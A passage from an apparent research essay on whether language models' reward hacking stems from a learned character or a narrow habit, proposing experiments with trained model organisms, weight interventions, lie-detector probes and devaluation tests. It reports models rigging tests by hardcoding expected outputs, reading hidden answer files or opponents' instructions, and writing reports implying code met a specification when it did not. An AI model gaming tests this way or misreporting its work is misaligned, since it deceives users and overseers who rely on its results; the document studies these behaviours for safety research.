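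A model may cheat in nearly every game after its first cheat just because it has learned where the file is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding the file in each game and always reads it once it knows the location. It would cheat in about 41% of its games overall and in 100% of the games after its first cheat, with no change in its willingness to cheat. Roth and colleagues found that models often needed several games to discover the hack, so knowing the file's location probably accounts for much of the repetition. To check, researchers could tell a fresh model where the file is and see whether it starts cheating immediately.

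### Self-control or situation?

Criminologists have long argued over whether people offend because of a stable lack of self-control or because of their situation. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, applied both ideas to language models. They began with a questionnaire that measures impatience through choices between a small payment now and a larger one later. A sentence about being under pressure raised the models' discount rate, a measure of impatience, 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when the sentence followed the models' earlier answers to the same questions. Ozer and Nti think a model takes the repeated question as a request to answer differently. That seems likely, and it is a reason to be careful with any personality test for models.

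Their coding experiment is more relevant. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also said that a task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. In a later extension, Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. In one solution, it wrote a correct search algorithm but added a line that returned the expected value for the exact input in the bad test, which is almost the same as the working-days cheat.

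GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas about work. The habit explanation easily accounts for the difference from the coding tasks, because passing tests may well have earned reward in training, and there is no obvious reason why choosing shortcuts in written dilemmas would have. A model with a stable corner-cutting character should have chosen at least a few. However, the dilemmas clearly labeled the honest option, while the coding tasks gave instructions that couldn't all be satisfied, so the two parts of the study didn't really offer the same choice.

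Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying the specification took priority, that the model should leave the contradicting test failing, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. Cheating stopped in all 280 attempts by seven models. A rigid habit would probably have persisted in a few attempts, but the result could be explained by either a flexible habit that depends on the wording or an obedient character that had misjudged what the user wanted.

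The reports that models wrote after cheating suggest a difference in character. In nearly all the cheating attempts, the model recognized the conflict in its reasoning. Kimi K3, which cheated in 69% of its attempts, clearly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of 83 cases. Gemini never did, and in 64 of 120 cases its report implied that the code followed the specification. Kimi looks a bit like the test-gamer, who rigs tests but is honest, and Gemini like the corner-cutter. The resemblance is limited because each report described the same code that contained the cheat, and a model could have learned separately how to write reports that users accept.

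Pressure had no clear effect. Threats and repeated criticism raised cheating slightly overall, and a note that a human auditor would review every change lowered it, but neither effect was statistically significant after the planned correction. In an unplanned analysis of the three registered models that cheated, criticism for repeated failure raised cheating from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown had no effect. Roth and colleagues found that telling models their existence depended on winning made little difference. We might expect a humanlike character to care more about its existence than about criticism, but the Assistant may not be humanlike in that way.

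### How much can breadth show?

A habit could also produce broad misbehavior. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how repeated reward from a flawed evaluator could turn a local shortcut into a general way of pursuing whatever the evaluator can be made to reward. A model might learn to look for the answer file in any task that has one, as Fel and colleagues' model did when it moved from number puzzles to chess. Such a habit would be very broad, but every act it produced would help the model score well if someone were scoring the result.

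Narrow misbehavior doesn't have to come from a habit either. Someone who cheats on taxes may never cheat at cards. In Roth and colleagues' larger benchmark, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of trials but read a hidden solution in only 10%. Grok 4.1 Fast read hidden solutions in 56% of trials and never tried to rewrite an opponent's instructions. A general willingness to cheat predicts these figures badly, but a character with scruples about particular kinds of cheating could produce them, as could one that hadn't found some of the files.

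Misbehavior can spread to new situations or to new kinds of acts, and it helps to separate the two. New kinds of acts are fairly good evidence of character when an evaluator wouldn't reward them and when people who do what the model was trained to do also tend to do them. For example, both conditions are met if a model trained on poisoned recipes then advises someone to steal cargo. Lying about its goals is weaker evidence, because a model that only sought reward would do that too.

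Misbehavior that occurs only in a narrow range of situations is good evidence of a learned cue only if the cue makes no sense for the character. A villain might plausibly behave well until someone mentions his old ship. It is much harder to see why he would appear when told never to, and that response is the best behavioral sign of habit in any of these experiments.

One model can misbehave across ordinary questions and do so more often in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. They propose that training changes a model's general tendencies and also adds others tied to particular contexts. Character more naturally explains the 20%, while a learned cue more naturally explains the rise to 65%. But the 20% may also depend on cues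 that nobody has identified, because ordinary chat questions are a context too.

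## What would a decisive experiment require?

Behavior alone may never distinguish the two explanations, since each can account for both broad and narrow misbehavior. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* describes a similar problem in past research on learned helplessness. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't stop later failed to escape shocks they could have stopped. For decades, the usual explanation was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. A rival explanation was that animals are passive under long shocks by default, and learn to suppress this passivity when they can control the shocks. Both explanations predicted the same behavior in every shock experiment.

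The two explanations of helplessness predicted different results for interfering with the brain. On the rival explanation, the suppression runs through a region of the prefrontal cortex. Amat and colleagues silenced that region in rats while the rats were stopping their shocks by turning a wheel. If helplessness is learned from having no control, these rats should have been fine afterwards. They learned to stop the shocks, but in a new escape task a day later, they were as passive as rats that had never had any control.

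An experiment on character and habit needs a similar intervention. Many parts of the design below come from published work, but some have no published source, and the design as a whole doesn't come from any one proposal.

### Two sets of cheating models

Researchers would start with one base model and make two sets of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Every model in both sets should rig the tests for the working-days function and similar functions. One set would learn this from documents about a character who cheats, and the other from outcome reward.

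Two results that Marks and colleagues cite make the document method plausible. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although the training had included no examples of it doing so. Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse.

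*Shallow Beliefs* describes a method the experiment could use, which is to train a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents mixed equally with ordinary pretraining text. Its documents present reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, so this experiment would need different ones, perhaps about an Assistant that skips safety inspections and pads its invoices. The new documents shouldn't contain any code that recognizes tests, because a model could learn a habit of writing such code by imitation.

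The reward-trained models would see none of these documents. They would write date functions and receive a reward whenever the tests passed. As in Wu and Tang's experiment, the starting model should have had no earlier reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

The document-trained and reward-trained models also have to cheat equally often. Training on documents might produce cheating in 20% of attempts, while training with reward might produce it in close to 100%. An intervention could then seem to stop cheating only in the document-trained models because they cheated less to begin with. Researchers could avoid this by saving copies of the reward-trained models during training and using the copies that cheat as often as the document-trained models.

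Even if both sets of models misbehave at equal rates, one was trained on millions of words of prose and the other was rewarded for writing code, so any difference between them might come from the training method. Two more sets would help check this, one trained to imitate examples of rigged date functions and the other rewarded for many kinds of dishonesty. If narrow imitation and narrow reward leave the same trace inside the model, the trace is associated with narrow training rather than with reward itself.

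Training on all four sets should also use the same method, either LoRA or full training, since Drake and Eberstadt found that the two can leave different traces from the same data.

Finally, each set needs a control. The control for the documents could be an equal amount of text about a careful engineer, and the control for reward could be a copy that gets rewards just as often but regardless of what it does. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* reports a similar experiment with sixteen pairs of identical small language models. Both models in a pair took the same actions and got the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in every pair, so the link between actions and rewards can affect later learning even when the amount of reward is the same.

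### Training history doesn't guarantee mechanism

The training method alone doesn't show whether a model has learned a character or a habit. Reward may bring out a character, as it perhaps did when references to a "bad boy persona" began to appear in o3-mini's reasoning. Training on documents may also just make certain acts more likely, without creating a character.

Researchers studying lie detection have run into the same difficulty. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training might instead have led the model to believe the claim, or to repeat it as a "conditioned reflex". They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviors, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

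Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models and checked what each one believed. One model treated its user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The translation is better evidence of the model's belief than the denial alone, because the translation task had nothing to do with denying the belief.

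This check is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test models whose lies they can already detect in some way. Similarly, proving that a reward-trained model cheats from habit would require the test that researchers are trying to develop.

Researchers could avoid the circle by planting a habit by hand, though this proposal has no published source. The toy calculation of a habit's internal signature used a direction c for failing tests and a direction a for returning the expected outputs. Researchers could add the connection η a cᵀ to an honest model's weights. If the model then rigs tests, they would know the mechanism because they wrote it. They may need connections in several layers to get working code. For comparison, they could tell the original model to play a corner-cutting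 programmer. A test that can't distinguish the edited model from the prompted one won't be much use on harder cases.

A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post suggested an experiment that could show whether reward has brought out a character. Researchers would train a model on documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach. Training the model to like the beach should then make it more likely to express John's other tastes. In the present experiment, the documents could describe John as a programmer who rigs tests and likes Renaissance art, and Sam as one who writes honest code and likes Dutch painting. The researchers would then reward the model for passing weak tests. If it developed a taste for Renaissance art, reward would have brought out John, since passing the tests doesn't depend on opinions about painting. If it didn't, reward might still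 have brought out some other corner-cutting character learned in pretraining, so only a positive result would be informative.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* proposes a more radical control: repeating the reward training on a network that never learned language and so has no characters to strengthen. Such a network couldn't write a date function, but it could solve puzzles whose answers it can access. If its cheating spread between puzzles in the same pattern as a language model's, that pattern wouldn't require a character.

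### Putting the predictions in writing

Before training starts, proponents of both explanations would write down how likely they think each result is. Related work rarely tests rival theories directly against each other. The same paper audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. Only three tested a named theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive.

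The register might include the expected rate of deceptive progress reports for the persona explanation, and a ranking of tasks by their similarity to date functions for the habit explanation. Both sides should also agree beforehand on which layers to intervene on, how strong each intervention should be, and how large an effect must be to count. Otherwise, someone could try dozens of layers and report only the one that worked.

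### Removing one kind of cheating at a time

Suppose researchers remove a representation of dishonesty, and the document-trained models stop cheating while the reward-trained ones continue. The two kinds of cheating might have different causes, or reward might have produced a more robust version of the same cause, one that survives any moderate disturbance.

Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they infer how the mind works from brain injuries, so they look for a double dissociation. Some patients can hardly speak but understand what they hear. That alone could mean that speaking is harder than understanding, so any injury affects speech first. But other patients speak fluently and understand very little, which suggests the two abilities depend on partly separate processes.

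For cheating, a double dissociation requires another intervention that stops the reward-trained models and leaves the document-trained ones cheating. The obvious candidate is to cut the link between failing tests and the cheat. Let ΔW be the change that training made to the weights of one layer. If a and c have length 1, then aᵀΔWc measures how strongly training linked the tests to the cheat, and

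ΔW → ΔW − (aᵀΔWc) a cᵀ

removes that link and keeps everything else that training changed. This intervention follows from the toy calculation and not from a published experiment. With invented numbers, a clear result would look like this:

| Rate of rigged tests | No intervention | Dishonesty removed | Link cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-trained models | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| Reward-trained models | 60% | 55% | 10% |

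A dishonest programmer also has to notice that tests are failing, so cheating from character may use a connection between c and a. The formula therefore removes only what training added. But if the documents strengthened the same connection that reward did, cutting it would stop both kinds of cheating, and there would be no double dissociation.

An intervention can also fail for reasons unrelated to either explanation. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations, the removal made no difference (26.6% of answers were misaligned, against 26.7%). Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and none removed the disposition. So before researchers conclude from a failed intervention that a link doesn't exist, they should show that the same intervention works on a model with a planted habit.

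### Controls for style, topic and chance

Any direction that separates dishonest speakers from honest ones may also pick up how they write or what they write about. To check for this, Nadaf built style and topic subspaces from the same number of description pairs as the persona subspace, and decided in advance that an overlap above 0.30 would be too much. Both overlaps were below that. An experiment on cheating should also remove the style and topic subspaces, because a low overlap is only indirect evidence about what removing them would do.

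Random directions are a fairly easy comparison to beat. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used a harder one in *The Geometry of Lies*. They had models play deceptive and honest roles, using a published set of roles plus ten of their own, and took the difference in average activations as a direction for deception. In Llama 3.3 70B, this direction detected lies better than directions built from randomly chosen roles, but adding the ten new roles improved on the published direction no more than adding random roles did. A supposed direction for a corner-cutting programmer should likewise do better than directions for randomly chosen characters before researchers label it that way.

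Experimenters also need to check what else the intervention removes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. After each intervention, the model should still be able to write honest code, rig tests when a user asks, and play a dishonest doctor. Without checks like these, a result like Nadaf's, in which the narrow bad advice also disappeared, is hard to interpret.

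### Alice, Bob and a lie detector

A router could make the results of both interventions misleading. In Marks and colleagues' example, a denial about the 2024 Olympics could come from Alice, who is lying, or from Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A commenter on their post proposed telling these apart by training a probe on ordinary deception by the Assistant and checking whether it also detects deception by persona switching. Another pointed out that researchers could deliberately build a model that switches personas, since language models easily learn to do this on cue.

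The test needs two models that give the same denial, word for word, one trained to have Alice lie and the other to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know. The result depends on what the probe detects. A probe that detects a lying speaker should respond to Alice but not to Bob. A probe that detects a mismatch between the words and the information stored in the network might respond to both, because the network still contains Alice's knowledge while Bob is speaking.

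When a model plays a conspiracy theorist, a probe might score its statements against the default Assistant's beliefs or the theorist's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes. Many failed on the role-play data, and all eight failed at least one of three tests for misleading cues.

Al Zami and colleagues came closer to the Alice and Bob case, though they didn't train a switching model. They asked about hazardous subjects, because models sometimes say they don't know the answers to such questions when they do. For Llama 3.3 70B, they had 78 lies and 112 honest denials, all using the same sentence. Directions built from deceptive roles separated the lies from the honest denials no better than random directions did. On lies about knowledge, those directions mainly tracked the wording of the reply.

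Al Zami and colleagues got better results with a different direction. They took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denial after each one. The difference in average activations between the two sets gave them a "knowledge direction". It separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on a fourth.

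For Alice and Bob, it might therefore be best to measure both whether the network has the answer and whether the current speaker is lying. If both models scored high on knowledge but only the one with Alice scored high on lying, Bob's denial would be misleading even though Bob was not lying.

A probe may also miss Bob because it is a poor probe. Cooney and colleagues found that three detectors had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie, where guessing gives 0.50. So a probe's failure to flag Bob is informative only if the same probe flags a trained Alice.

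Researchers could run a simpler check, without a probe, by asking about the Olympics and some other event from 2023 in the same message. Bob should know about neither, while Alice only has to hide the Olympics. A more selective router could pass this check by switching back to Alice halfway through the answer, but Marks and colleagues expect routers to be fairly simple.

### Making the reward worthless

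The experiment could also include outcome devaluation, psychologists' test for habit. In the animal version, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenter makes the food less attractive. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes doing this by letting the rat eat until it is full, and *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes pairing the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. The rat then gets the lever back, but no food comes. Rats tend to press less after moderate training, which suggests they were pressing to get the food, but they often keep pressing after extensive training.

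Telling a coding model that nobody will run its tests has a drawback, because it changes the prompt. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* suggests instead setting the reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the model. In that phase, the working-days model might review other people's code, with reward for judging whether it meets the specification and none for code that merely passes its tests. The model wouldn't write any date functions, so nothing would punish the cheat directly.

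Researchers would then repeat the original prompt word for word, with no further training. A model that rigs tests in order to pass them should now do so less often, while a model that has only learned to respond to failing tests by cheating should cheat as much as before, because nothing has weakened that link. Another copy of the model would go through a similar phase that devalues an unrelated outcome, to check whether extra training of any kind reduces cheating.

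The same paper adds two checks that would make the result easier to interpret. Researchers would train one copy of the model briefly and an identical copy at length, since a habit that comes from repetition should appear only in the second. They would also ask the model what outcome each response leads to. A model that hasn't learned that rigging passes the tests can't adjust when passing becomes worthless, so continuing to rig them wouldn't be evidence of a habit. Beigi and colleagues' model might have failed this check early in its training, when it didn't yet seem to have learned how its trick worked.

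Even then, devaluation separates habit only from goal pursuit and not from character, as these cases show:

| | Stops when passing tests loses its value | Continues anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest or careless character is involved | A programmer who rigs tests to get home early | A programmer who is sloppy by nature |
| No such character is involved | A system that pursues reward for its own sake | A link from failing tests to the cheat |

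*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* also notes that goal-directed control and habit can together produce a single action. But devaluation is more useful when combined with the interventions on character. If the cheating continues both after passing loses its value and after researchers remove the representation of the character, the explanation in the bottom right cell is the best one left.

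### Unlabeled models, then a real one

Once the tests work on models with planted causes, analysts should try them on new models without knowing how those were made. Cooney and colleagues describe games like this in other safety research, where a red team builds models and a blue team tries to identify the bad ones. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) did something similar on a small scale. It trained a classifier on activations from a harmless model and a fully reward-hacking one, then tested it on unseen models for which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the training examples were hacks. Mixed models would also be useful, such as ones trained on the documents and then on reward, or ones with a router.

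Scoring the analysts against the training records would be a mistake, because a model's training method may not match the mechanism behind its misbehavior. Suppose ten models were trained on documents and ten with reward, and reward training brought out a persona in three of its ten. A perfect test of mechanism would disagree with the records on those three and score 85%, while a test that only detected leftover traces of the documents could score 100%.

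A better experiment would have the analysts predict which of the two interventions will stop the cheating in each model, and then have a separate team test both on every model. The predictions could be scored without relying on the training records. If 20 models each clearly responded to only one intervention, someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The 20 models would have to be trained separately, because even a thousand answers from one model show only how that model works.

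The last stage would test a model whose cheating arose in ordinary training, using copies saved before and during reinforcement learning. Outsiders rarely have such copies of the most capable models, so a developer would probably have to run this stage or provide the copies. Researchers would measure each copy's representation of the dishonest character and its link between tests and cheating, to see which strengthened before cheating became common. They would fit new detectors to each copy, since training can move a representation away from the direction an old detector measures.

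The order in which changes appear isn't enough to show what caused them. Researchers could return to the copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and repeat the training several times, removing the character's representation in half of the runs. If cheating still develops at the same rate in those runs, and the models can still portray a dishonest programmer on request, then the cheating didn't require this character. The network might learn to represent the character along another direction, so researchers would need to search for it again after training.

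Some results would count against treating character and habit as separate kinds. For each model, researchers could plot the share of cheating that stops when they remove the character against the share that stops when they cut the link. Two clusters would suggest two kinds of cheating, while a continuous spread with most models in the middle would suggest that cheating usually involves both character and habit. The study would need models from many training mixtures, because including only the purest cases would produce two clusters by design.

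| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Each intervention stops one set of models and not the other, and the analysts' predictions for unseen models are mostly right | Character and habit are different mechanisms, and researchers can tell them apart |
| Removing the character stops both sets, and cutting the link stops neither | Reward on a narrow task brought out a character, so the character explanation covers reward-trained cheating too |
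| Cutting the link stops both sets, and removing the character stops neither | The documents built a habit, and describing a character isn't enough to create one that drives the cheating |
| Both interventions partly reduce cheating in most models, in proportions that vary smoothly with the training mixture | The difference is a matter of degree |
| Both interventions work on the planted models, but neither is selective in any trained model, and analysts do no better than guessing | The distinction is empty for these models, at least as far as these tests can detect |
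| Analysts can identify how each model was trained but not which intervention will stop its cheating | The signatures are traces of training history and not causes of the cheating |
| The two sets separate cleanly, but the cheating in the ordinary model survives both interventions | Both mechanisms can exist, but something else is at work in the ordinary model, such as pursuit of reward for its own sake |
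| The interventions fail even on the planted models | The tools aren't good enough yet, and the experiment supports neither explanation |
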